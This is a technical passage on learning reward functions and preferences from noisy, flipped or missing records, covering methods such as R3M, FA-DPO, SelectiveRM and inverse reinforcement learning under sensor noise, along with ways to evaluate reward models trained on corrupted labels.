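Flips therefore multiply the loss by one constant and add another. As long as ε is below one half, this does not change which reward function has the smallest average loss. The sigmoid loss also limits the influence of false records of obvious choices. At a reward difference of 6, the gradient from a flipped record has a magnitude of about 0.0025, the same as from a correct one.

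However, a symmetric loss preserves only the order of the options. The sigmoid loss keeps falling as the learned difference in an option's favour grows, whether 51 or 99 per cent of the records favour that option. We therefore can't use the learned differences to judge whether one large advantage outweighs several small ones.

Nishimori and colleagues prove that the right order is enough for training to improve the original model's answers on average. They assume that the better of two answers wins more than half of the correct comparisons, and that every pair of answers has some chance of appearing in the data. The original model must also be able to produce every answer, and some answers must be better than others. The theorem doesn't give the size of the improvement.

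They extend the result to recorders that err more often in one direction, for example by missing clicks on the right-hand answer. Swapping the two answers' positions reverses the label, so swapping them at random averages the two error rates. This doesn't help if the errors depend on the options themselves. Suppose an agent chooses the lottery 52 per cent of the time, but a clerk records one in ten of those choices as the sure outcome. The lottery then appears in only 46.8 per cent of records, and no loss function can recover the agent's true preference order from those records alone.

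### An offset for each suspect record

When errors are concentrated, a single flip rate corrects some records too much and others too little. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give each record its own correction. Their method, R3M, adds an offset δᵢ to the utility difference in record i, so that the recorded choice has probability

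1 / (1 + e^(−(Δᵢ + δᵢ))).

A positive offset makes a surprising record more probable without changing the utilities. To stop the program from explaining away every record, R3M adds a penalty of λ to the loss for each unit of offset. For given utilities, the best offset is

δᵢ = max(0, log(1/λ − 1) − Δᵢ).

At λ = 0.3, for example, log(1/λ − 1) is about 0.85. A correct record with a difference of 6 gets no offset. A flipped record of the same choice has a difference of −6 and gets an offset of 6.85, which reduces its pull from 0.9975 to 0.3, since no record's pull can exceed λ.

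Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M recovers the true rewards if the number of wrong records grows more slowly than the number of records. A recorder with a constant error rate of 5 per cent doesn't meet this condition. The theorem also provides little evidence that the offsets help, because its proof uses a penalty equivalent to λ = 1 in the formula above. One unit of offset always reduces a record's loss by less than 1, so at that penalty every offset is zero and R3M gives the same result as an ordinary fit. The evidence for the offsets therefore comes from the experiments.

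In their first experiments, Bukharin and colleagues used simulated robots and artificial labels. A program labeled which of two movements had the higher true reward and, in one version, reversed the labels for the pairs with the largest differences in reward. The researchers then trained each robot with the reward learned from these labels. A score of 1 in the table means the robot did as well as one trained with the true reward.

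| Labels reversed | HalfCheetah: ordinary fit / R3M | Ant: ordinary fit / R3M | Hopper: ordinary fit / R3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.19 / 0.29 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.15 / 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.09 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.26 | 0.08 / 0.16 |

R3M did better in eight of the nine cases, but the gains were only 0.03 to 0.12, often smaller than the variation between runs. With a quarter of the labels reversed, both methods did badly. Part of the remaining gap might persist even with perfect records, because the methods are compared with training on the true reward, not with training on correct labels. R3M also did better in all 18 cases where the artificial labels imitated an erratic or short-sighted chooser, but those labels represent choice errors rather than recording errors.

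Bukharin and colleagues also applied R3M to DPO on two sets of human preferences, one for dialogue and one for summaries, without adding any errors. The language model Claude 3 Sonnet compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 800 prompts for each task. R3M raised the trained model's win rate from 59.9 to 64.1 per cent for dialogue and from 57.7 to 62.1 per cent for summaries. It gave an offset to 1.2 per cent of the dialogue records and 10.8 per cent of the summary records.

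Claude agreed with the recorded preference less often when the record had an offset, which suggests that R3M found some wrong labels. Nobody knows the correct labels in these datasets, so the gap between R3M's results and those from clean data is unknown. Bukharin and colleagues also reversed up to 20 per cent of the labels at random, and R3M still did better than ordinary DPO.

### A flip rate for each record

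Xu and colleagues' method, FA-DPO, estimates a separate flip probability for each record from the length of the two answers, how predictable the text is to the model, and the difference in the answers' scores. A logistic formula converts a weighted sum of these features into a probability εᵢ, which replaces the uniform ε in the likelihood.

If εᵢ is one half, the record has no effect on training. If it is above one half, the method treats the record as more likely false than true, and training favours the answer recorded as worse. The method can therefore correct a group of records that are mostly reversed, but a mistaken flip probability can also make it reverse correct records.

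Xu and colleagues tested the method by adding artificial errors to two public datasets. They used a randomly initialised formula of the same kind to give each record a flip probability, then flipped every record whose probability was at least 0.8. They adjusted the formula to reach the desired share of flips. They let FA-DPO use only the length features, to simulate a mismatch between the assumed and actual causes of error. The table shows how often a small language model, Pythia-1B, scored the preferred answer higher in unaltered test records.

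| Method | UltraFeedback: no added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped | HH_Golden: no added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% | 98.9% | 83.5% | 58.6% |
| Label smoothing | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% | 99.2% | 82.5% | 60.9% |
| Robust DPO | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% | 96.8% | 87.8% | 56.8% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% | 99.6% | 98.1% | 98.8% |

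With 40 per cent of the records flipped, FA-DPO was 19 percentage points more accurate than DPO on UltraFeedback and 40 points more accurate on HH_Golden. Its accuracy was within about 2 points of its level without added flips on UltraFeedback, and within about 1 point on HH_Golden. Robust DPO and label smoothing helped much less, presumably because they treat all records as equally likely to be wrong.

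The UltraFeedback results with added flips are not strictly comparable with those on clean data, because Xu and colleagues removed close comparisons from the training data before adding flips, which reduced it from about 61,100 records to 42,400. FA-DPO's accuracy in these tests was lower with 10 per cent of records flipped (67.2 per cent) than with 40 per cent, so factors other than the number of errors must have affected the results.

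FA-DPO had a similar advantage with larger models on UltraFeedback. With 40 per cent of preferences flipped, it raised accuracy from 65.0 to 78.9 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 62.1 to 78.5 per cent for Mistral-7B. Xu and colleagues report no results for these two models without added flips.

The artificial errors suited the method because they came from the kind of formula it assumes. Real recording errors may depend on the time of day, the device or the clerk, and the text of the answers would then reveal little about them. An analyst could add these details as features, but this test doesn't show how well that would work.

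The method also has to learn the preferences and the flip probabilities together. Xu and colleagues prove that it recovers the right preferences given the right flip probabilities, and that it quickly finds the right flip probabilities given the right preferences, but it starts with neither. It relies on neural networks' tendency to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors, so it trains the flip formula in a warm-up stage and then updates the two models in turn.

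On HH_Golden with 20 per cent of the records flipped, accuracy was between 97 and 99 per cent with the warm-up and between 77 and 85 per cent without it. Ordinary DPO reached 83.5 per cent, so there was little or no benefit without the warm-up. The warm-up may not help if the errors are so common or so regular that a network learns them early. A real preference that applies only to long answers could also look like a high flip rate in records of long answers.

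### Leaving some records unmatched

Pan and colleagues use optimal transport, a mathematical method for finding the cheapest way to match one collection of items to another. Their records label one answer at a time as good or bad, instead of comparing two. The method matches these labels to a reward model's predictions. The cost of matching the label of answer i to the prediction for answer j is

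(distance between the meanings of i and j) + (loss if label i is compared with prediction j).

A match has a low penalty if the two answers have similar meanings and the label agrees with the prediction. If the program had to match every label, it would also have to fit the false ones. Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, therefore requires it to match only a share κ of the total and leaves out the labels with the highest penalties. The method doesn't strictly keep every record, but the program repeats the matching throughout training, so a record it leaves out at one step can return later.

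Suppose three answers are almost identical, but two are labelled "good" and one is labelled "bad". The model gives each a probability of 0.8 of being good. The loss is then −log 0.8, or 0.22, for each "good" label and −log 0.2, or 1.61, for the "bad" one. If κ is two-thirds, the solution with the lowest loss leaves out the "bad" label, even if that label is the correct one.

Pan and colleagues designed the method for errors that depend on the content of the record, but in their main test they flipped 20 per cent of the good labels and 20 per cent of the bad ones, regardless of content. The table shows the mean squared error of the predicted labels on unaltered test data.

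| Dataset | No correction, 20% flipped | SelectiveRM, 20% flipped | SelectiveRM, 5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.056 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.120 | 0.107 | 0.104 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 | 0.057 | 0.052 |

At a flip rate of 20 per cent, SelectiveRM reduced the error by 24, 11 and 36 per cent on the three datasets. Its advantage over the best competing method was much smaller, between 0.001 and 0.005. The lowest flip rate in these tests was 5 per cent, so the exact gap to clean data is unknown. The last column suggests the gap is at least 0.003 to 0.007, unless the method does worse on clean labels than on slightly noisy ones.

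Most of the improvement came from leaving records out, and comparing meanings added less. A version that could leave records out but ignored meaning had errors of 0.065, 0.109 and 0.062, while a version that compared meanings but had to match every record had errors of 0.067, 0.116 and 0.072.

Pan and colleagues also used the reward models to train language models, then tested whether the language models refused harmful requests. With Qwen2.5-7B, the share of responses that another language model judged safe rose modestly, from 72.7 to 74.5 per cent on one set of requests and from 21.7 to 26.8 per cent on a second set.

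SelectiveRM works best when the share of records it leaves out is close to the true error rate, which Pan and colleagues estimate with Cleanlab. In their tests, they knew how many labels they had flipped, and they chose datasets in which Cleanlab had flagged few of the original labels. On HH-RLHF, the same rule would leave out about 39 per cent of the records at each step, including many that are probably correct.

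## Reconstructing events from noisy or incomplete observation

The corrections so far treat each record separately. When a sensor tracks an agent over time, the readings before and after a doubtful one can also help correct it, because an agent can only move between neighbouring places. If a satellite receiver puts a taxi on one street, then on a parallel street, then back on the first within a few seconds, the middle reading is almost certainly wrong. An analyst can tell this without knowing the driver's preferences.

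The analyst can use such constraints to reconstruct one sequence of events and then learn from it as though it were correct. Alternatively, the analyst can treat the true events as unknown and infer them together with the reward function.

### Cleaning before learning

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) cleaned their data before inferring preferences from it. They collected satellite positions from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. The positions were sparse, so they used a particle filter to fit them to a map of over 300,000 road segments. A particle filter tracks many guesses about the taxi's position. It moves each guess along the roads, compares it with the next reading, and replaces the guesses that fit badly with copies of those that fit well. Ziebart and colleagues then divided the fitted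 routes into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, too cyclic or too noisy.

They applied inverse reinforcement learning to a fifth of the remaining trips to estimate drivers' preferences for each type of road and turn, then tested the resulting model on the other 7,403 trips. On average, the predicted route matched 78.8 per cent of the distance the driver covered, compared with 72.4 per cent for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. It matched at least 90 per cent of the distance on 53 per cent of trips, compared with 43 per cent for the fastest-route model.

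The same particle filter had processed the test and training trips, so these scores measure agreement with reconstructed routes. If the filter tended to wrongly place taxis on the larger of two parallel roads, both sets would contain this error. The model would score well while exaggerating how much drivers like large roads.

Cleaning can also discard most of the data. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) started with over 1.7 million taxi trajectories from Porto. It removed trajectories that had missing data, contained loops, lasted under two minutes or went too far from the city, as well as those for which the particle filter failed to settle on a route. This left 19,359 paths, just over 1 per cent. If the filter fails mostly in narrow streets, the remaining paths provide little evidence of drivers' preferences about narrow streets.

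Learning route preferences has since become a commercial application. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports that route accuracy improved by 15.9 per cent for driving and 24.1 per cent for two-wheelers.

In *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Shinde and Doshi (2025) reconstruct a computer intruder's actions from audit logs before inferring the intruder's preferences. These logs list every interaction between programs, files and network connections, and can grow by gigabytes a day. Shinde and Doshi build a graph of which event led to which, trace it back from a known sign of the attack to the point of entry, and then trace it forward to find everything the intruder affected. They match parts of this graph to templates for actions such as downloading a tool or deleting evidence, then apply inverse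 reinforcement learning to the resulting sequence of actions.

Nobody knows the intruders' true preferences, so Shinde and Doshi check whether two learning methods agree. Both methods use the same reconstructed sequences, however, so a wrong template could cause the same errors in both.

### Treating the true events as hidden

Cleaning the records commits the analyst to one version of events, even when another is nearly as likely. To keep both versions, the analyst needs an observation model, which gives the probability of each sensor reading for each possible true event.

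Suppose an agent goes either left or right, and the current estimate of its utilities implies that it goes left with probability 0.9. A sensor that is correct 80 per cent of the time reports "right". Either the agent went left and the sensor was wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, or the agent went right and the sensor was correct, which has probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The probability that the agent went left is therefore

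0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 0.69.

A move to the left is still more likely, although the reading has lowered its probability from 90 to 69 per cent. In the next estimate of the utilities, the analyst can count this reading as 0.69 of a move to the left and 0.31 of a move to the right, without having to choose between them.

### Expectation maximization and the patrolling robot

Shahryari and Doshi (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, applied this idea to whole sequences. In their main experiment, one robot patrols a hallway while another hides in a room and tries to reach a goal without being seen. To time its move, the hidden robot has to learn the patroller's reward function. It can see the patroller only occasionally but can hear it through a microphone.

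Sound intensity falls with the square of the distance, so a single reading suggests how far away the patroller is but not what it is doing. Rising intensity suggests it is approaching. Shahryari and Doshi therefore fit a curve to the sound within each time step and use the curve's parameters as the observation. Their observation model assigns a probability to each observation given the patroller's state (its position and orientation) and action. An earlier framework by Kitani and colleagues did not include actions.

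The patroller's reward function has two features, one for moving forward and one for turning round, and the hidden robot has to learn the weight of each. It does so by expectation maximization, which alternates between estimating the events and estimating the weights:

1. Start with random weights and calculate the policy they imply.
2. For every possible trajectory T (a full sequence of states and actions), calculate how probable it is given the readings. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to Pr(readings | T) × Pr(T). The first factor comes from the observation model. The second comes from the current policy and from the known probabilities of where each action leads.
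3. Count how often each feature occurs in each trajectory, and average the counts using the probabilities from step 2.
4. Find new weights under which the patroller would be expected to produce these average counts. If step 3 suggests that it turns round on 12 per cent of steps, for example, the new weights should imply the same rate.
5. Calculate the new policy and return to step 2, until the average counts stop changing.

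Steps 2 and 3 are the expectation step, and step 4 is the maximization step. There are usually far too many trajectories to list. With three actions and 30 time steps, there are about 206 trillion sequences of actions alone. Shahryari and Doshi therefore approximate the average by Gibbs sampling. The sampler starts with one trajectory, repeatedly redraws a randomly chosen part of it given the neighbouring steps and the readings, and averages the counts along the way.

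Shahryari and Doshi compared expectation maximization with a simpler method that picks, at each time step, the state and action that make the reading most probable, and then learns from that trajectory. They added increasing noise to the readings in simulations of the patrol and of a drone that the learner could only hear. They measured the inverse learning error, which is how much worse the learned policy performs than the true one when scored with the true reward function. Expectation maximization had the lower error, especially under heavy noise, but they present the noise levels and errors only as graphs.

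Each method also had ten runs on physical robots, with a limit of 30 minutes per run. The intruder reached the goal unseen in seven runs with expectation maximization, in four with the simpler method, and in one when it attacked at a random time. Ten runs per method are too few to show that expectation maximization works better than the simpler method, because a gap of at least three would occur about a quarter of the time even if both had the same chance of success.

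The simpler method was also a weak baseline. It treats each time step in isolation, so a burst of background noise could make the patroller appear to jump down the hallway. Choosing the single most probable trajectory among those physically possible would remove such jumps. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from keeping many possible trajectories rather than from ruling out impossible ones.

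### A Bayesian method for noise and gaps

Suresh and Doshi (2021), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, describe expectation maximization as slow and liable to stop at a local optimum, an estimate that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Their alternative searches directly for the most probable reward function R given the readings. This is the one that maximizes

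Pr(R) × Σ Pr(readings | T) × Pr(T | R),

where the sum runs over every trajectory T. With several recorded sequences, the program multiplies their sums together. Pr(R) is the prior, which states how plausible each reward function was before any observation. Adding up the trajectories is called marginalizing, and "MAP" stands for maximum a posteriori, the value that is most probable after the data are taken into account.

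For the single choice between left and right, the sum equals the likelihood from the previous section with a flip rate of 0.2. The newer formula also links steps, because Pr(T | R) is zero for any trajectory the agent could not have followed.

The method also allows for occlusion, where something blocks the sensor's view and there is no reading. It adds up the possible readings for the blocked steps as well, and saves time by searching forwards and backwards from the visible steps to find which readings are plausible. The program looks for the maximum by adjusting the weights in the direction that raises the formula's value fastest. This search can stop at a local optimum too.

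Suresh and Doshi compared the Bayesian method with HiddenDataEM, an earlier expectation maximization method for occluded data, after adding the same observation model to HiddenDataEM. Their first test simulated a drone watching a fugitive cross a grid of 16 sectors, some hidden by forest. When the fugitive reached its goal, the noisy camera had a 30 per cent chance of placing it in a neighbouring sector instead. They varied the share of hidden steps from 10 to 40 per cent, with noise at 0 or 30 per cent, and then varied the noise from 20 to 45 per cent with nothing hidden. Each result was the average of ten batches of ten trajectories. The Bayesian method had a much lower inverse learning error, and its error grew more slowly as more steps were hidden, particularly at 30 per cent noise. HiddenDataEM was slightly faster.

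In the second test, a robot arm learned to sort onions from 12 recordings of a person sorting them. People walking past the camera hid about four states per recording, and the vision software misread the onion or the person's position about 30 per cent of the time. The arm then sorted 50 artificial onions with each learned policy.

| | Bayesian method | HiddenDataEM |
|---|---|---|
| Onions sorted correctly | 41 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
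| Share of binned onions that were blemished | 92% | 62% |
| Share of blemished onions that the arm binned | 77% | 64% |

The Bayesian method also learned more than ten times as fast here. Some of the sorting errors may have come from the vision software, which the arm also used while sorting, rather than from the learned preferences. The Bayesian method also used a prior, so its lower error may not come entirely from how it handles hidden events.

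### How a wrong estimate can persist

All these methods use the current estimate of the agent's preferences to interpret the readings, so a wrong estimate can lead the program to discount the readings that contradict it. Suppose the agent goes left half the time, so that a sensor with 80 per cent accuracy reports "left" and "right" equally often. The table shows where the estimate settles from two starting points, given plenty of readings. In the last column, the program starts by assuming an accuracy of 80 per cent but re-estimates it in every round.

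| Starting probability of left | Always choosing the likelier event | Weighing both events, accuracy fixed at 80% | Weighing both events, accuracy re-estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

A program that always chooses the likelier event treats every "right" reading as a sensor error, because left still has a probability of 69 per cent after such a reading. Its estimate becomes that the agent always goes left, and further readings cannot change this. Weighting both events by their probabilities, using the correct sensor accuracy, avoids the problem. The estimated probability of left then falls from 0.9 to 0.83 in the first round and to 0.51 after ten.

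When the program also has to estimate the sensor's accuracy, it can attribute the "right" readings to sensor error. From a starting value of 0.9, it estimates that the agent goes left 81 per cent of the time and that the sensor is correct only half the time. These estimates fit the readings exactly as well as the true values do.

Calibrating the sensor separately prevents this. The analyst can send the agent, or a stand-in, along a known route and count how often the readings are wrong. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) similarly uses fixed rates for detecting an event that happened and for correctly reporting that none did, rather than revising them as new data arrive. Calibration conditions should match those of actual use, since changes in lighting caused some of the misreadings in the onion study. A wrong calibration also distorts the result.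 If the agent goes left 90 per cent of the time and the analyst believes that the 80 per cent accurate sensor is 90 per cent accurate, the estimated probability of going left settles at 0.80 instead of 0.90.

Starting from several different estimates also helps. If they all lead to the same answer, the starting point probably didn't determine it. If they lead to different answers, the analyst can keep the one that makes the readings most probable. In the last column of the table, the two answers fit the readings equally well, so the analyst can't use the readings to choose between them.

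Anschel and Keren (2026), in *WoRD*, use a similar safeguard to infer where a moving person, vehicle or robot is heading. They point out that some existing filters commit to whichever destination fits the first noisy readings slightly better, and then cannot recover. Their program uses a model of movement learned from earlier trajectories to reconstruct the path separately for each possible destination, then compares how well each reconstruction fits the readings. In tests on simulated robots, pedestrians at intersections and vehicles at roundabouts, it kept considering several destinations while the path was still ambiguous. The program chooses from a known list of destinations and does not estimate a utility function, so it supports the safeguard only by analogy.

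The analyst can also hold back some sequences recorded by a better sensor, such as a camera with a clear view. If the agent goes left half the time in these recordings, an estimate of 0.81 must be wrong. The held-back sequences should cover the same situations as the rest of the data, since a patroller may behave differently in the part of the hallway that the camera records.

For some problems, the analyst can avoid local optima. To infer the cost function that the agent minimizes (the reward function with its sign reversed), Wang, Ringh and Zhang (2026), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems*, estimate averages over the true states and actions instead of reconstructing individual trajectories. For example, if a sensor adds random errors with an average of zero and a known variance, the average squared reading exceeds the average squared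 true position by that variance, so the analyst can subtract it.

The remaining calculation is a convex optimization problem, so any local optimum is also the best overall. Wang and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true cost function as the data grow and the approximation becomes finer. They assume that the cost is a weighted sum of known features and that the noise has a known distribution, which calibration can supply. They also assume that the noise does not depend on the agent's state or action, which is false for a camera that fails mostly in one part of a building.

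### Missing entries

The first methods for occluded sequences ignored the hidden steps. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), Bogert and Doshi did this in 2014, also with patrolling robots, and switched to expectation maximization in 2016. *A Hierarchical Bayesian model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* (2021) explains that ignoring hidden steps leaves everything the agent did in them out of the feature counts. For example, if a patroller always turned round behind a pillar, the counts would include none of its turns.

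Suppose an agent makes 100 trips, 50 to the left and 50 to the right, but parked lorries hide 30 of the left trips from the camera. If the analyst deletes the missing trips, 20 left and 50 right remain. The agent then appears to go left only 29 per cent of the time, and the Bradley–Terry model gives a utility difference of −0.92 instead of zero. Deletion would not have caused this bias if the camera had missed left and right trips at the same rate. If the camera also failed more often at night, the analyst could still estimate daytime and night-time preferences separately, but an average over all the surviving trips would give too much weight to the day.

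Filling in the gaps from the current estimate doesn't remove this bias. Assuming that 29 per cent of the 30 missing trips went left gives 29 per cent again, but the figure now seems to rest on 100 trips instead of 70. Filling them in once from an initial guess of 90 per cent gives 47 per cent, which looks better only because the guess was wrong in the opposite direction. Refilling the gaps from each new estimate brings the figure back down to 29 per cent.

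Rare situations are the most at risk of bias when missing observations are filled in. *Missing Data Multiple Imputation for Tabular Q-Learning in Online RL* (2025) studies a related problem, in which a program learns from its own rewards but sometimes can't observe its state. It finds that filling in the missing state may cause little bias for a state that occurs almost all the time, but could cause serious bias for a rare one.

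Filling in gaps works better when there is evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's preferences. If the camera sees the agent enter one end of a covered passage and leave by the other, the agent must have walked through it, whatever it prefers. A gap can also be evidence. If the analyst knows the lorries hide 60 per cent of left trips and no right ones, every missing trip must have gone left, and the estimate returns to 50 per cent. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) compared two ways of inferring an agent's goal from the same observations. One used only the moments when the observer detected the agent, while the other also used the moments when it did not. The second was more accurate, mainly because failing to see the agent in a place suggests it was somewhere else.

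Sometimes the records omit something the agent knew. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who prescribe treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, who are a quarter of the total, and treatment B to the rest. If the data omit blood pressure, the analyst may conclude that B is the better treatment and that the doctors make a mistake 25 per cent of the time.

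Benac and colleagues estimate how much missing information it would take to explain the recorded decisions, without trying to recover that information. They first fit one reward function to all the recorded sequences and hold it fixed. They then look for the smallest adjustments to the reward in each sequence that would make the agent's actions close to optimal. Large adjustments suggest that the agents were using information that the data lack.

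They tested this by hiding information. In simulated navigation tasks, the adjustments had an average size of 1.2 when one hidden yes-or-no fact determined a single turn, 1.1 when one hidden fact determined two turns, and 2.7 when two hidden facts determined one turn each. In a simulation of cancer treatment, the average size rose from 0.54 to 0.91 and then 1.65 as they hid more of the patient's condition. With real intensive-care records, it was 13.7 when the program had only the time, 13.6 when it also had some measurements that barely predict treatment, and 5.6 when it had all the recorded variables.

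The adjustments therefore seem to track information that matters for decisions rather than the number of variables. With all the variables included, they also raised the share of intensive-care decisions that the model matched from 63 to 89 per cent. This is weak evidence for the method, because the program fits the adjustments to the same decisions it then matches. Interpreting the adjustments as missing information also depends on Benac and colleagues' assumption that the clinicians acted almost optimally. If a clinician made a real mistake, or a clerk recorded the wrong treatment, the program would count that as missing information too.

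## Checking how much accuracy is left

After deleting, correcting or reconstructing suspect records, the analyst must then check how good the resulting utility function is. The assessment depends on the measure used, because a utility function can predict nearly every choice the agent makes and still lead a program to choose badly for the agent.

### Three measures

In the running example, the false record at p = 0.65 moved the estimate of x from 0.6 to 0.675 without causing a conflict. The most common measure of accuracy is agreement with held-out choices, which the analyst does not use for the estimate. If the held-out values of p cover the range from 0 to 1 evenly, the estimate predicts the wrong choice only between 0.6 and 0.675, so agreement is 92.5 per cent. The error in the utility difference is 0.075 for every choice between the middle outcome and a lottery. Acting on the estimate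 loses at most 0.075 in utility per choice, and less than 0.003 on average.

If every decision were at p = 0.65, the estimate would match none of the agent's choices and the agent would lose 0.05 each time. The error in the utility difference would still be 0.075.

| Measure | What the analyst needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with held-out choices | Correct records of other choices | The size of each preference, and trade-offs absent from the test |
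| Error in utility differences | The true utilities, or many repeated choices | Whether the error changes any decision |
| Utility lost by acting on the estimate | The true utilities and the decisions to be made | Errors that affect only other decisions |

The measures can diverge much further. In an earlier example, flipping 10 per cent of the recorded choices led the estimate to rank a bundle worth 3 above a single good worth 4. That estimate agrees with held-out choices of the same kind as those recorded as often as the true utility function does, but a program that acts on it picks the bundle over the single good, so the agent loses 1 unit of utility.

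### Held-out records with the same errors

Held-out records usually come from the same recorder as the rest, so they contain the same kinds of error. If an estimate predicts a share a of the agent's actual choices and the recorder flips records at a uniform rate ε, the estimate agrees with a share

ε + (1 − 2ε)a

of the held-out records. With 10 per cent flips, even a perfect predictor of the agent's choices scores only 90 per cent. A score of 86 per cent means that the estimate predicts 95 per cent of the actual choices.

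*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) argues that a noisy held-out set is still reliable for choosing between models. The formula supports this for uniform flips, because the score rises whenever a rises. At a flip rate of 10 per cent, a model that is 5 points better at predicting actual choices scores only 4 points higher, so the analyst needs somewhat more records to see the difference.

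Concentrated errors can make a worse model score higher than a better one. Suppose a clerk records every choice about one product backwards, and those choices make up a tenth of the records. A model that has learned the clerk's errors can score 100 per cent on held-out records, while a model that perfectly predicts the customers' real choices scores 90 per cent. An analyst who selects the model with the higher score would then choose the wrong one.

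Reward models have a similar problem. Developers often evaluate a reward model indirectly, by using it to train a language model and asking people to judge the results. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that human approval is then both the training signal and the test, so failures in training and evaluation will be correlated.

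### Reward models trained on swapped labels

Wu, whose participants rarely noticed swapped choices, also measured how swapped labels affect reward models. Wu randomly swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50 per cent of 160,800 training pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, then tested each model on the same 8,552 unaltered pairs. At each swap rate, Wu trained DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) five times with different random seeds and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion parameters) three times.

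Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model scored the preferred answer higher, changed little at low rates of label swapping. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10 per cent of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20 per cent and 4.5 points with 30 per cent. At 50 per cent, where the labels contain no information, it fell by 17.4 points to the level of chance.

The average reward margin fell much faster. According to a curve fitted to the results, it halves at a flip rate of 16.3 per cent for DeBERTa and 32.6 per cent for Gemma. The Bradley–Terry formula broadly implies this faster fall, since uniform flips shrink utility differences but preserve their order. With unlimited data, however, the formula implies that small differences halve at a flip rate of 25 per cent and larger ones at lower rates, so Gemma's higher figure must also reflect its training or the fitted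 curve. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more corruption, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

Many rankings also changed, even though accuracy fell only slightly. With 10 per cent of labels swapped, DeBERTa ranked 11.3 per cent of test pairs differently from the clean model. For accuracy to fall by only 0.9 points, about 6.1 per cent of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2 per cent from wrong to right. Some of these changes would probably also appear between two clean models with different random seeds. The corrupted models also relied more on superficial features. With 50 per cent of labels swapped, the rank correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.39, although the labels gave no reason to prefer long answers.

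Wu then concentrated the errors by swapping either the 30 per cent of pairs with the largest reward margins or the 30 per cent with the smallest. In both designs, swapping the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping the large-margin pairs left it largely intact. DeBERTa ranked 40 per cent of test pairs differently from the clean model after the small-margin swaps, 23 per cent after the large-margin swaps, and 20 per cent after the same number of random swaps.

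This result is surprising because flipping a single record of a clear choice shifts the estimate more than flipping one of a close choice. Wu attributes the result to the model learning disproportionately from close pairs. The experiment also reversed every pair in the selected group, which is more extreme than a recorder erring more often on close choices. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that errors in close choices are harmless.

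### Selecting the best of many answers

A reward model that ranks most pairs correctly may still perform poorly when used to pick one answer from many. For each of 200 prompts, Wu generated 64 answers with a language model and used each reward model to select the highest-scoring answer from samples of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64. Wu then scored the selections with the clean reward model.

When the clean model chose the answer, its score for that answer rose by 0.335 as the number of candidates increased from one to 64. The gain shrank as the share of swapped labels increased and was effectively zero at 50 per cent, where selection was no better than picking an answer at random. Yet every corrupted model gave its own selections higher scores as the number of candidates grew.

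Those rising scores are not evidence of improvement, because the highest of 64 random numbers tends to exceed the highest of two. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 64 is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. A developer who watches only the model's own score will therefore see it rise whether or not anything has improved.

The clean model is an imperfect judge because it was trained on the original HH-RLHF labels, and Wu estimates that 10 to 15 per cent of those are already noisy. If the same model both made and judged the selections behind the 0.335 gain, a gain was also guaranteed. The experiment did not train a language model on the corrupted rewards, which could do more damage because training can repeatedly exploit the same error.

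Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested both selection and training. They made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels, then treated each in turn as the true reward function and the other nine as estimates of it. This gave 90 combinations. For each, they calculated

(J(estimate) − J(start)) / (J(true) − J(start)),

where J is the average true reward of the original language model (start), or of the outputs after optimizing for the estimated or the true reward. A value of 1 means that nothing was lost by using the estimate, 0 means no improvement, and a negative value means that optimization made the outputs worse.

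Accuracy only partly predicted this ratio. Their rank correlation was 0.75 when the reward model was used to select the best of several answers and 0.61 when it was used to train the language model by reinforcement learning. Reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. Testing with five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlations slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for selection and from 0.64 to 0.67 for training. The "true" reward functions were also reward models, most trained on flipped labels, so the correlations may differ for human preferences.

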